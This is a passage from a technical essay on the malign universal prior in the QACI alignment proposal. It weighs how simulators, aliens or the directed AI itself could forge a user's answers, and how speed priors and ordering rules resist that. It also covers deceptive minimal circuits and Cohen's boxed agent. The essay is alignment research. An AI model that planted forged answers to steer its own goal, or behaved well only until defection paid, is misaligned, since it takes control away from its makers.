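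Lloyd's limit stops a forger in any single history, but the universal prior adds up the weight of all histories. The many-worlds interpretation therefore lets alien superintelligences forge the random part of any file, which Leake had left as an open question. The prior penalizes such a forgery as much as it penalizes the real hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Bits to select the history | Extra bits to select the copy | Total |
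|---|---|---|---|
| The real Marsh | n | 0 | n |
| Simulators who run every branch | 0 | n | n |
| Simulators who guess N files at random | n − log₂ N | log₂ N | n |
| A thief, or an AI that holds the file | n | 0 | n |
| A chance copy, when another record also contains the file | n | n | 2n |

The last row shows where random bits do help, but only if the identifying data contain the file more than once. If the file appears only once, a patch of noise that happens to equal it takes n bits to specify, the same as the real file, and the patch may have a shorter address than Marsh's disk. Suppose the makers also copy the file into a later record, such as a log of the AI's launch. In the real history the disk caused the log entry, so the bits that select the branch specify both. A chance copy has to match a file that the log has already fixed, which takes another n bits. This extra record doesn't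 protect against a deliberate forger, who writes both records and so needs the n bits only once.

Random bits would also help if the real hypothesis could produce them without a longer description. In a deterministic universe with a short description, the file follows from the laws and the starting state, while a forger who guesses must still specify all n bits. But a forger who computes our universe exactly also gets the file without specifying those bits. So in either kind of universe, the difference between forgers is whether they have enough computing power to run our history.

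This suggests that records with a lot of structure that only our history explains would make better identifying data. A program that runs our physics assigns Marsh's scan the same probability that physics does. A forger with too little computation for that has to use a model of brains, language and events that needs less, and that model will waste bits. If a record contains a billion bits of information and the forger's model wastes one bit in every million, the forger loses 1,000 bits, which would far outweigh the 20-bit leads in the ledger.

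Leake and Persson include such records as two large "observations", μ₁ and μ₂, in their formula. The makers produce μ₁ before the question file, and μ₂ after it but before the AI's launch. The observations would probably contain an explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a dump of Wikipedia and a copy of a language model. If the code in μ₂ includes the finished formula, then μ₂ also contains the question file. This provides the double record that chance copies fail to match.

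Aliens in our universe should find these records hard to counterfeit. Lloyd estimates that simulating the universe accurately on a quantum computer takes at least as many operations as the universe has performed. Nobody inside it can simulate its whole history, let alone all the branches, so aliens who have never observed Earth would have to guess the contents of its encyclopedias from a rough model.

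Simulators elsewhere may have no such problem. *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes a direct method, in which they run whole universes and pick out the important users of the prior. It also says that this is most likely intractable and that they would have to settle for a method that needs less computation. Even so, any simulators that can run our history exactly limit how much structured records can gain. If those simulators hold one part in 1,024 of the counterfeits' weight, the gain is at most 10 bits, however large the records are.

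Leake has considered going further and letting an observation stand for the entire internet, treated as a fixed mathematical object whose entries the AI fetches only when it needs them. Leake hoped this might stop aliens from producing the data by brute force, but thought the security risk of connecting the AI to the internet probably rules it out. The added structure would hinder weak forgers, who would have to guess it, but not strong ones, who already have it.

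### Secrecy, hashes and signatures

A maker might instead try to hide the data. Buono distinguishes being unable to see data from being unable to compute with it, two obstacles that cryptographers usually treat together. An observer who sees only how many 0s and 1s a string contains cannot tell 01 from 10, however fast their computer is, and this would be true even if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. Secrecy keeps a forger from seeing the data, while a hash only makes the forger's computation hard, so a forger with unlimited computing power could overcome it.

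Secrecy works against a thief on Earth. It fails against simulators who run Marsh's history, because they can read her disk inside the simulation.

If the makers include only a 256-bit hash in the formula, leaving out the scan and file, a forger can test guesses, which was impossible before. Trying 2^256 inputs, about 10^77, is well within Lloyd's limit for the universe, and standard quantum search needs only about 2^128 steps. The hash would need about 800 bits to withstand a quantum attacker limited to 2^399 operations, and no length would withstand an attacker with unlimited computation.

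Shortening the data to a hash makes it ambiguous, because many different files share each hash value. For an eight-billion-bit file and an 800-bit hash, the average number is 2^7,999,999,200. A formula that contains only the hash accepts any of these files, and a very short program can find one by trying strings in order until the hash matches. The formula could then pick out that arbitrary string, which takes little more than 800 bits to describe, instead of Marsh's brain. The makers could require the string to look like a brain scan, but they would then have to define that requirement formally.

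QACI uses a hash for a different purpose, to mark answers. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set three conditions on it:

- The AI must be unable to compute it, even with superhumanly clever tricks, while people outside the AI can. They suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to a classical one.
- It must take longer to compute than the correct programs for finding the file could afford to run.
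- Different inputs should rarely give the same output.

The second condition is the most useful because it stops a file-finding program from making up an answer and tagging it, instead of reading one that exists in the world. But at the provisional length of 2^31 bits, the tag would leave about 730 megabytes of Marsh's one-gigabyte file for the answer.

The tag uses no secret key, so anyone who has the question and the answer can compute it. It is therefore not a signature in the ordinary sense. A matching tag shows only that someone with enough computing power processed that question and answer, not that Marsh did. Aliens with quantum computers could tag their own answers, and simulators could do so easily.

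Giving Marsh a private key would not fix this. The formula would need the matching public key to check her signatures, and unlimited computation can recover a private key from a public one. Simulators who run her history could instead read the private key directly from her computer.

Hashing the data can also keep the AI from working out what its goal implies. In 2012, in a discussion of Christiano's pointer, Wei Dai imagined replacing the brain data with a hash long enough to avoid collisions. The formula would first recover the data by brute force and then continue as before, so the goal would be mathematically unchanged. People who know what the hash stands for can still say that the goal probably counts torture as bad, but an AI that cannot break the hash cannot infer this from the formal definition. Dai concluded that designers cannot assume the AI can follow all the reasoning about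 its goal that they can.

Christiano replied that the AI does not have to work this out from the definition. It only has to recognise that people have "powerful predictive models for other humans", and it can then borrow those models or ask. Dai objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow anything. Dai also found it unclear what the AI would ask, or how anyone could answer, when nobody knows how to define torture formally.

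*The formal goal is a pointer* offers some support for Christiano's side. It argues that makers need to point strongly at human values but don't need to know what they are, because a self-improving AI will acquire a very good model of them while learning about the world. That seems right for an AI that can tell which person the formula points at. If the formula contains only a hash of the scan, the AI can't tell who the person is from the formula and may not understand its goal. The makers could show it the scan separately, since checking that a scan matches a hash is easy, but the AI could then copy everything that identifies Marsh.

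### Copying the file

In computer security, a replay attack means recording a valid message and sending it again later, without needing to understand the message or break any code. A random file is open to the same attack, however long it is, because a counterfeit hypothesis that copies the file needs no more bits to specify it than the real hypothesis does.

The AI has the file, and it or its successors may one day control a great deal of matter. By Lloyd's estimate, the matter within the horizon could hold about 10^80 copies of a one-gigabyte file, but the addresses of the copies matter more than their number. Suppose that 250 of the 600 bits that lead to the real Marsh are the address of her disk. Copies in places with short addresses could gain at most those 250 bits on her. By comparison, the simulators' lead in the worst starting case was 20 bits. Without a further rule, the AI could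 therefore become by far the most dangerous forger.

The random file fixes the start of the period in which such copies can exist. Within Marsh's own history, nobody could have written her file before her computer generated it, except by coincidence. The file doesn't fix the end of that period, so the makers need a rule for it.

### Putting the answer before the AI

Leake's early sketch of QACI states what the rule has to achieve. It should hold even if the AI fills almost everything it can reach with fake question-and-answer pairs that are as easy to find as possible. Leake's solution is to count only pairs that came before the AI existed. For Marsh it works like this:

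1. Take one hypothesis about the universe, meaning a program that computes it.
2. Find the places where that universe contains the question file, with a weight for each.
3. Replace the file with a question, compute forward, and find the places where an answer appears.
4. Find the AI by some string of bits that identifies it, and take its first instance.
5. Discard every combination in which the question does not come before the answer, or the answer does not come before the AI.

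"Before" here means causally before, so an event counts only if it could have influenced the later one. Leake took the idea of consulting a user in the AI's past from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who has proposed a causal test for finding the user. Leake also preferred hypotheses that each contain a single universe, because a program that runs every possible computation would contain countless instances of the AI, none of which would be first in a useful sense.

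The rule works because the AI cannot change its own past. It can build any number of copies of Marsh's disk, and even stage scenes in which a fake Marsh answers a question before a fake AI starts. These copies and scenes all come after the real launch, so step 5 discards them.

If the makers identify the AI by its code in step 4, and that code already existed in February, a question file from March comes too late and the rule discards the real Marsh. A better marker is a second random file, generated at launch and built into the AI. Nobody can know its contents before launch, so nobody can plant an early copy that moves the cutoff back.

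They also have to delay the launch. Marsh never answers a question in the real history, so the formula has to compare a date in the hypothetical week with the date of the real launch. If her computer generates the file on 1 March and she would answer on 8 March, a launch on 3 March leaves no valid answer. A delay of eight or nine days is enough, even though her reflection takes a year, because every step of the chain uses the same hypothetical week.

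Leake's sketch allows the order to be a matter of confidence, so a doubtful combination may lose weight without being ruled out. That would be too weak here, because a filter that cuts the weight of forged pairs to a millionth of what it was removes only 20 bits, while the AI's copies might be 250 bits ahead. The exclusion has to be absolute, and hypotheses that misplace the first AI have to be extremely improbable.

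A program that looks for the first instance of the AI in only one kind of storage may miss the real AI and find a later copy in the right format. Every forgery made between the two would then pass as early. To prevent this, the formula should set a single cutoff for each universe, using all the reasonable ways of reading that universe. If each reading program has its own cutoff, the AI only has to stage a false launch for one of them.

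### What the 2023 formula requires

The formula that Leake and Persson published in 2023 contains only part of the rule. It chooses a starting state for a universe and finds μ₁ in that universe's future. It then looks for the question file q and for μ₂ in the future of the state that contains μ₁. Write Fut(x → y) for the degree to which the state containing y lies in the future of the state containing x. The formula requires

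Fut(q → μ₂) > Fut(μ₂ → q).

The question has to come before the second observation. Leake calls this way of writing the condition a bit hacky. The condition includes neither the answer nor the AI. The formula searches for the answer anywhere in the future of the altered question, with no end date. Leake and Persson also considered locating the AI's action or its running code, but were not sure this would help much with the failures that worried them.

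The formula sets no last date. It only favours the match closest in time, and it does this separately for each pair of programs that find and replace the file. This protects well against a later copy that the same pair would find, but less well against a copy in a different format. If the AI stores its forgery in a format that Marsh's computer never used, some other pair of programs reads it, and there is no earlier match for that pair.

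Such a forgery still loses weight with the square of its delay. If the real answer comes after a week, a forged one that comes after a year has 1/52² as much weight, a loss of about 11 bits. After a century the loss is about 25 bits. If an AI could make its forgery 30 bits easier to describe than Marsh's answer, the forgery would outweigh the answer despite the delay. The formula makes this harder by letting the searches share information. A description of how to read a certain laptop's memory counts once, and each search then adds only a date and a range of memory. A forgery in a different format needs its own description, which adds to its length.

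A counterfeit can also satisfy the condition on μ₂, because the condition applies to whichever copy of μ₂ the formula has found. The AI has μ₁, q and μ₂, so it could replay all three in full and in the right order.

The physics in the formula is a provisional sketch, and it weakens the order further. Leake and Persson define one state as lying in the future of another if it appears after more steps from the start of the universe. The definition multiplies the weight of reaching the first state by the weight of reaching the second, both counted from the start, and does not require a path between them. Taken literally, it could count an answer in a different branch of history as following from Marsh's question. Each state is also a state of the whole universe, so a disk a billion light-years away counts as later even if no signal could have reached it, whereas a causal order would exclude it.

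The makers can fix all this without giving up the design. They would have to add the AI's launch marker to the objects that the formula finds, require the answer to come before that marker, and define the future by paths from one state to the next.

The formula does penalize running time. It divides the weight of each pair of programs by the number of steps they take, so a pair that takes twice as long loses one bit. A state of the universe also loses about two bits each time the number of steps needed to reach it doubles. These penalties lower the weight of enumeration, and later defences build on the same idea.

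One definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggest also changes how much weight copies have together. Under the ordinary universal prior, 1,024 programs that are each ten bits longer than another program together have the same weight as that program. Under the suggested definition, each extra bit divides the weight by four, so the 1,024 programs together have only 1/1,024 of the shorter program's weight. Large numbers of copies at ordinary places then count for little. The drawback is that the same rule doubles every advantage that comes from a shorter program, so a 20-bit advantage becomes a 40-bit one.

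### The entry in the ledger

A complete ordering rule excludes the AI's own copies. The starting leads in the ledger did not count these copies, so the rule prevents a large loss but does not improve those leads.

The defences against duplicates in our own universe cover different periods. The random file excludes anything made on Earth before Marsh's computer generated it, and the ordering rule excludes anything made after the launch. Only secrecy protects her during the eight or nine days in between, when a hostile AI that stole the file and the observations could plant a forgery that passes every test. Distant aliens could not have received the data in time and would have to guess it, which the structured records make difficult.

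Neither measure puts simulators in other universes at a disadvantage if they can simulate our history. They incur the same n-bit penalty as the real Marsh, and they can stage the question, the answer and the launch in the required order.

The simulators may even gain from the ordering rule. Every extra object the formula has to find needs an address, and simulators can put their objects side by side. If it takes 30 bits to find the AI's server from Marsh's disk and 10 to find the simulators' version, the rule puts her at a 20-bit disadvantage. The makers can avoid most of this disadvantage by writing the launch marker to the same disk, right after the question file. The entries below assume they do.

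| Attacker | Random file | Structured records | Complete ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulators in other universes | 0 bits | 0 bits if they can run our history | 0 bits |
| Distant aliens in our universe | 0 bits | about 1,000 bits (illustrative) | excludes copies that could not have influenced the launch |
| A hostile AI on Earth | excludes earlier copies | 0 bits once it has stolen them | excludes copies made after the launch |
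| The AI that the formula directs | 0 bits | 0 bits | excludes all its copies, up to 250 bits of lead (illustrative) |

Since the simulators' weight dominates the three starting cases, the counterfeits' leads stay at −20, 0 and +20 bits.

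## Charging hypotheses for computation

Simulators who can run Judith Marsh's whole history pass every test of data and dates. The universal prior makes this easy for them because it weighs a program only by its length, however long a simple universe must run before it produces a civilisation and a forged answer. A stronger preference for short programs would favour the simulators even more whenever their program is the shorter one. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) attributed the problem to "too much compute". The makers could penalise each hypothesis for its running time as well as its length.

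### Gentle charges and steep ones

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a prior in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a variant that is easier to compare with the universal prior:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x).

The sum again runs over the programs p that produce the data x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. A program's penalty in bits is ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x). Doubling the running time therefore adds one bit to the penalty, as much as making the program one bit longer.

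Schmidhuber built his own version from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of length up to i gets 2^(i − ℓ(p)) steps, so an extra bit of length halves a program's time as well as its weight. Filan and colleagues showed that the result equals, within a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2ℓ(p))/t(p, x). Every advantage in length therefore counts double, as it does under the definition of simplicity that Leake and Persson suggested.

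Both versions penalize the logarithm of the running time. A steeper penalty grows in proportion to the running time. If each step adds c bits to the penalty, the weight becomes 2^(−ℓ(p) − c·t(p, x)).

The difference is enormous at the scales that matter here. Suppose a brain performs 10^16 operations a second. A year of Marsh's thought then takes about 3.2 × 10^23 operations, which adds 78 bits under the logarithmic charge. Lloyd's 10^120 operations for the universe add 399 bits. As an intermediate case, Lloyd's limit on operations per second allows Earth's mass about 5 × 10^92 operations over 4.5 billion years. The last column assumes a proportional charge of one bit per 10^20 operations.

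| What the program computes | Operations | Logarithmic charge | Proportional charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One brain for a year | 3.2 × 10^23 | 78 bits | about 3,200 bits |
| Earth in full physical detail | 5 × 10^92 | 308 bits | 5 × 10^72 bits |
| The universe within our horizon | 10^120 | 399 bits | 10^100 bits |

Filan and colleagues proved that if a program can produce the data in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the data's length, the number of wrong predictions their variant makes grows only with the logarithm of that length. Like the guarantee for the universal prior, this doesn't protect an answer that nobody checks. The variant is computable, unlike the universal prior, although their method takes time doubly exponential in the length of the data. Computability has a drawback for Marsh, because nostalgebraist's doubt that simulators could work out what an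 uncomputable prior favours applies less to a computable one.

### Whether 400 bits can favour a model of one brain

The makers would most like to favour a stand-alone model of Marsh's brain, because a program that contains only her has no other inhabitants to interfere. Such a model runs fast, but at one bit for each of roughly 10^14 synapses, its program is 10^14 bits long. If our universe is deterministic, the program that computes it and finds Marsh needs only the 600 bits of the running example, plus 399 for time. The logarithmic charge adds 321 more bits to the universe program than to the brain model, so the charge would have to be about 300 billion times larger to offset the difference in length.

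In a quantum universe, the brain model and the program for the universe are closer in length. Chance events shaped Marsh's brain, and both must specify how those events turned out, so those bits cancel. The brain model is shorter only if it uses fewer than 921 bits (the universe's 999 minus the brain's 78) on details that physics would have predicted. That is less than about one bit in every 100 billion, and nobody knows how to describe a brain that efficiently.

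A charge proportional to computation favours the brain model at almost any rate. A rate of only one bit per 10^106 operations adds 10^14 bits to the universe model, which makes its total equal to the brain model's. The makers could raise that rate by a factor of 10^83, and a year of Marsh's thought would still add only about three bits. The same charge would also remove every counterfeit that has to compute a universe.

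If the makers keep the logarithmic charge, the real universe still has to compete with the simulators' universes, and the outcome depends on which program computes more. Let t_R be the number of steps that lead to the real Marsh's data and t_F the number that lead to the forgery. Then

gain for the real Marsh = log₂(t_F / t_R).

A program that contains simulators who run our history exactly also computes the rest of their universe. If one part in 1,024 of all that computation goes to our history, Marsh gains 10 bits, and if one part in a million does, she gains about 20. Simulators would lose far more by writing out every possible version of her random file, but they can avoid that loss by writing a single random guess.

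Shortcuts can make the charge for computation favor simulators over the honest explanation. Simulators might compute Earth in full detail and the rest of the sky only roughly. If their whole universe needs no more than 5 × 10^92 operations, they have a 91-bit advantage over a program that computes everything out to the horizon. The honest explanation can use the same shortcut, but only if the shortcut can be specified in a short program.

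Structured records make such shortcuts harder, which is a reason to combine these records with the charge for computation. For example, an encyclopedia contains star catalogues and the history of astronomy, and a forger that modeled the sky only roughly would have to guess their contents.

### Reasoning about simulators without running them

A counterfeit may not need to compute a universe. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considered aliens who build real planets like Earth, which the essay calls zoos, and interfere with what happens there. A speed prior seems to penalise this hypothesis because a zoo needs a large world around it. Taylor did not expect the penalty to work, because a program could reason abstractly about the probability that Earth is in a zoo without representing the zoo's surroundings. Such reasoning can be short and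 fast.

The first commenter on the essay objects that the reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would output. That is true if the answer depends on one civilisation's particular tastes. But simulators who expect programs to guess their answer have a reason to choose one that is easy to guess. Matolcsi's proposal, an AI that serves all simulators on average, would suit them well because a program could work it out by general argument.

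The extra reasoning would add very little to the charge for computation. If a program already models Marsh's year and reasoning about simulators adds 1% to its running time, a logarithmic charge rises by 0.014 bits. A charge of one bit per 10^20 operations rises by about 32 bits. The main obstacle for such a program is the length of the instructions that make it reason this way, and Cohen estimated only 30 bits for a program that makes the anthropic update itself. Charging for time therefore does little to answer Taylor's objection.

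### Cohen's unambitious agent

Michael Cohen penalised hypotheses for the computation they use in a design for an agent that does not seek power, called BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent acts only to maximise the current episode's reward, so any power it gained outside would come too late to help. But the agent has to learn this by weighing programs that might describe the world, so Cohen needed a prior that penalises models in which the agent's actions affect its rewards through the outside world.

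The draft in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) charged for time by multiplying a model's weight by a constant β, slightly below 1, for each step the model took during an episode. Christiano noticed that it charged for running the model but not for running the program that wrote the model's description. With β at 0.999, an episode that took 10^15 steps of physics would incur a penalty of about 1.4 trillion bits. For a few extra bits of length, the writing program could compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and store them in a table for the model to look up. The charge would begin to matter only once N was too large for any program of about a trillion bits to specify. Cohen conceded the point and later changed the prior.

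Wei Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an objection about the length of programs. Known methods for simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system, so a penalty on running time can push the true physics far down the ranking. The leading model might then be an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on such a computer. It would invent fast ways to predict the operator, predict accurately for a while, and then choose an output that lets it take control.

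Cohen answered by comparing two programs. Program A is the aliens' prediction method on its own. Program B simulates aliens who decide to run A and later deviate from it. B is slower, so a penalty on computation should favor A. Dai replied that B might still be much shorter, because describing A directly could take many bits, while describing something intelligent enough to discover A might take few. Dai imagined a robot stranded on a planet without technology and asked for the shortest program that would get it to another star. That program is probably a general intelligence that solves each problem as it comes up, since a list of all the solutions would be far longer.

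Christiano made the same point by comparing two description lengths. Suppose that physics takes n bits to specify and a fast, accurate approximation takes N bits, with N much larger than n. A program that contains the approximation needs all N bits, but a program that starts from the n-bit physics can simulate scientists who derive it. As an illustration, let N be 10,000, and let a 300-bit program produce a civilisation that finds the approximation after 10^60 steps. The logarithmic charge for those steps is 199 bits, which brings the total to 499 bits, about 9,500 fewer than the program that contains the approximation needs.

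The saving depends on searching intelligently. Trying every program of N bits takes about 2^N steps, which adds N bits under the logarithmic charge, so blind search saves nothing over writing the approximation down. *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) argues that hostile agents should get little weight under the speed prior. A commenter objected that solving linear equations by blind search takes time exponential in the number of unknowns, while Gaussian elimination, which has a short description, takes polynomial time. The commenter found the argument more plausible for problems without such a method, but doubted that such problems are a good model of intelligence.

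Cohen expected the best prediction methods to have short mathematical descriptions of their own, so aliens would have no advantage in length. He also proposed starting with a severe charge and relaxing it until the agent performed at a human level. Dai pointed out that nobody knows how wide the safe range is, or whether the agent would be useful anywhere within it. Marsh's makers could not tune the charge this way, because they never see an answer to compare with hers.

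On the logarithmic charge Dai seems to me to be right.

A proportional charge does better, since it can exclude hypotheses that simulate whole civilisations. Christiano agreed that a steep enough charge would probably exclude those, but thought simpler simulated scientists would remain.

The published design, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), penalizes memory use rather than computation time. During an episode, a model can use only ℓ cells of working memory, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ. Between episodes its memory is unlimited, so it can pause its simulation of the outside world while the operator is in the room and bring it up to date afterwards. A model that keeps simulating the outside world during the episode needs more cells. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi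 and Hutter, 2021) notes that the safety result requires this limit on storage, whereas Schmidhuber's prior and its successor limit time.

They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onward approaches 1. "Benign" here means only that the rewards in the model do not depend on outside events that the agent's own actions set off during the episode. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. In support of the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues found that the better-scoring agents on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, used more memory in larger environments.

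The theorem does not protect a value pointer. As Christiano noted about the draft, aliens could cause trouble any finite number of times before their model lost enough weight, and a single error is enough to ruin Marsh's formula. Copying the free phase would also help the forgers. Suppose the makers let hypotheses compute history for free and charged them only for memory during the hypothetical year. The formula fixes the first question in advance, so simulators could work out their answer in the free phase and carry it over. A finished answer of a few megabytes takes less memory than simulating Marsh, her room and her notes, so the charge would favour the forgery.

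### The smallest circuit

A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so each step of a computation needs its own gate. Ranking hypotheses by circuit size therefore penalizes computation very heavily. Taylor's essay mentions Christiano's related idea that neural networks are probably benign if they never use the same parameter twice, because every step then needs its own correctly set parameter.

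In *Open question*, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that predicts his behaviour could contain a hostile agent, and suspected that it could not. Such an agent predicts well only because it has concluded that doing so serves its goals. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and predict directly, without the step at which the agent might decide otherwise. This is hard to prove because the agent's calculations may be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could turn the large circuit into the smaller one.

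*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a conditional argument for the opposite conclusion. It considers a varied set of tasks, such as classifying images according to whatever training data come with them. It assumes that the smallest circuit that does well across the set works by learning, so that it searches for a good model for each task and then runs that model. It also assumes that on one task the search finds a deceptive model, which behaves well only until it has something to gain by behaving badly.

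Hubinger then merges the tasks into one. Each run draws one of the original tasks at random and uses that task's actions and rewards, with no way to move to another task. Doing well on the merged task is the same as doing well on average across the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. The merged task is a single problem whose smallest circuit produces deceptive behaviour. The circuit itself may have no hostile aim, but it works by searching for a model, and the fastest way to search for a model does not generally find the fastest model. Any safety that comes from the circuit being small therefore does not carry over to the model it finds.

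One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any kind of behaviour. It shows only that the question about a set of tasks and the question about a single task are equivalent. The argument therefore depends on its two suppositions. Another commenter doubted that the fastest program would learn at all, since it could contain the finished policies or a table of answers. Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of problems, while a learning method takes about the same time for each. His reply is convincing for a large variety of tasks, but less so for Marsh's formula, which has to explain one fixed record.

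*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) argues that a well-tuned penalty on computation time can largely prevent the malign-prior problem. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers ways to make the models found by a fast search inherit its bias toward speed.

For a value pointer, a more basic problem is that the smallest circuit omits everything the record does not require. This may remove a hostile agent's scheming, but it also removes any part of Marsh's mind that the record never exercised, including much of what she would need for a year of moral reflection. A circuit for that year would also need a separate gate for each of its 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

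### Who remains after a steep charge

A charge proportional to computation can exclude the simulators' universes and keep ours only if theirs take more computation. Our universe takes 10^120 operations, so charging it at most 100 bits requires a rate no higher than one bit per 10^118 operations. At that rate, simulators whose universe takes 10^116 operations are charged a hundredth of a bit, which gives them an advantage of almost 100 bits over the real Marsh. A higher rate would exclude her universe.

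Even the logarithmic charge can do this if the makers choose the wrong reference computer. Lloyd counted quantum operations, which gives a charge of 399 bits. If an ordinary computer needs about 2^n steps to simulate n interacting two-state particles, the logarithmic charge is about n bits. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the universe can store about 10^90 bits, so the charge for the true physics could be something like 10^90 bits. The makers should therefore count steps on a quantum computer.

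Once the true physics is excluded, the best remaining hypothesis may be an approximation of Marsh that takes little computation. Christiano has called it plausible that the computationally simplest model of a person in a box is a physical model of the box, though he was not especially optimistic. Under a steep charge of one bit per 10^20 operations, a model that uses ten times as much computing for the year is charged about 28,000 bits more, so the cruder model wins unless it fits the record worse by at least that many bits.

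Small errors matter more in a long reflection than in a short record. Suppose the approximation makes one wrong judgement in every 10,000 hours, and each mistake sends the rest of her thinking in a different direction. The approximation would almost certainly reproduce a morning's behaviour, but its chance of getting through a year of 8,760 hours without a mistake is about 42%. An answer reached after a mistake would not be Marsh's, though it would not be a counterfeit, since nobody chose it.

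The makers can avoid part of this by choosing carefully which computation to charge for, and the better choice is to stop the charge when the record is complete. If the logarithmic charge also covers the hypothetical year, a model in which Marsh answers after a minute gets an advantage of up to 19 bits over one in which she takes the full year. Stopping the charge at the end of the record does let a counterfeit fit the record by computing our universe and then add simulators without further charge. But that program has to describe both universes, so in the running example it is about 100 bits longer than the genuine one. Cohen estimates that even a counterfeit that only reasons about simulators would be about 30 bits longer.

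### Ten bits in the ledger

The ledger therefore includes a logarithmic charge that counts quantum operations up to the end of the record. The illustrative gain is 10 bits, assuming that structured records force the simulators to run our history exactly and that they use one part in 1,024 of their universe's computing to do so.

| Starting case | Lead before the charge | Lead after it | Real Marsh's share |
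|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | −20 | −30 | 99.9999999% |
| Level | 0 | −10 | 99.9% |
| Ahead | +20 | +10 | 0.1% |

The charge brings the counterfeits' share below 1% in the level case, but in the worst case they still outweigh Marsh by about 1,000 to 1.

The gain is fragile because it depends on the records. If simulators could compute Earth alone without fitting the data any worse, the charge would instead favor them by 91 bits, and their leads would become +71, +91 and +111. QACI's formula charges about twice as much for the universe's running time, which would double both the gain and the possible loss.

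A time penalty also cannot replace the rule that the answer must come before the AI. By Lloyd's formula, the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a forgery that the AI made a billion years after its launch would lose only about a fifth of a bit.

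## Limiting which hypotheses may compete

A counterfeit that starts far enough ahead can stay ahead despite any finite penalty for computation. The makers could instead decide in advance which hypotheses may compete and give all others a weight of zero, which no lead can overcome. But the same rule may exclude the true account of Marsh's data, and no amount of data can raise a weight of zero.

Let A be the set of admitted hypotheses that fit the data, and w(h) the weight of hypothesis h. Then

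share(h) = w(h) / Σ w(h′),

where the sum runs over every h′ in A. The shares add up to 1 whatever A contains. Suppose the real Marsh holds 99.9% and a counterfeit holds 0.1%. If a limit bars Marsh and leaves the counterfeit, the counterfeit's share rises to 100%, and its answer arrives in the same form as hers would have. The usual guarantee of good prediction holds only "provided the environment is in the hypothesis class", as a comment under *Proof idea SLT to AIT* notes.

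If the allowed hypotheses leave out the truth about one part of the data, conclusions about another part can also suffer. Vanessa Kosoy discusses this in the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), using a sequence whose even and odd bits follow different rules. Suppose one hypothesis is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin flips, though only a third of them are 1s. It loses about 0.08 bits of score on each odd bit, or about 82,000 over a million of them. A rival that models the odd bits better can therefore win even if it is worse on the even ones. In Marsh's case, a model that captures the scanner's noise well and her judgement badly could outrank one that does the reverse.

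### Programs below a fixed size and running time

The mildest limit allows every program of at most N bits that finishes within T steps. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) analysed a version in which every program has exactly N bits, all programs have equal weight, and each outputs probabilities. Short programs keep their advantage because if a program needs only K bits, the other N − K can be arbitrary padding. This means 2^(N−K) of the 2^N programs behave identically and together hold 2^(−K) of the total weight.

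For any admitted program q, Bushnaq proves that

expected loss of the limited predictor ≤ K(q) + expected loss of q,

where K(q) is the length of q without padding. If the process that really produced the data is too slow to be admitted, the loss of q includes however far q departs from that process. The guarantee therefore compares the predictor with the best program admitted, which may be a poor one.

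*Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses a diagonal argument to show that a computable predictor must exclude some hypotheses. Given any such predictor, one can compute a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rated less likely, so the predictor fails at every step. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, showed that a predictor can still learn any sequence whose generating process stays within a time bound that the chosen axioms prove to be finite. Such a bound could easily allow the 10^120 operations of our universe, but it would also allow simulators.

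The limit on length does little to protect the pointer to Marsh, whose program needs 600 bits beyond the shared data. If a single 580-bit program holds most of the counterfeits' weight, any limit that excludes it also excludes hers. If the weight is spread over many 620-bit programs, a limit of 610 bits would exclude them all, but nobody knows these lengths to within ten bits.

A limit on time could help far more than the logarithmic penalty, which gains ten bits, but it would be hard to set. If simulators use one part in 1,024 of their computing on our history, their program takes about 10^123 operations, so a limit between 10^120 and 10^123 would admit Marsh and exclude the simulators' program. But Lloyd's two expressions for the universe's operations already differ by a factor of more than 100, and the reference computer may need many steps to imitate one physical operation. With that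 much uncertainty, we could set the limit too high to exclude the simulators' program or so low that it excludes Marsh.

In the 2025 comment thread under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a critic of cut-offs expected them to be too low, because "Our universe is insanely compute inefficient." The defender didn't see this as a problem, and wanted only a computable predictor that works well. The defender pointed out that most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation. The critic answered that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, not by the approximations they use to work out its consequences.

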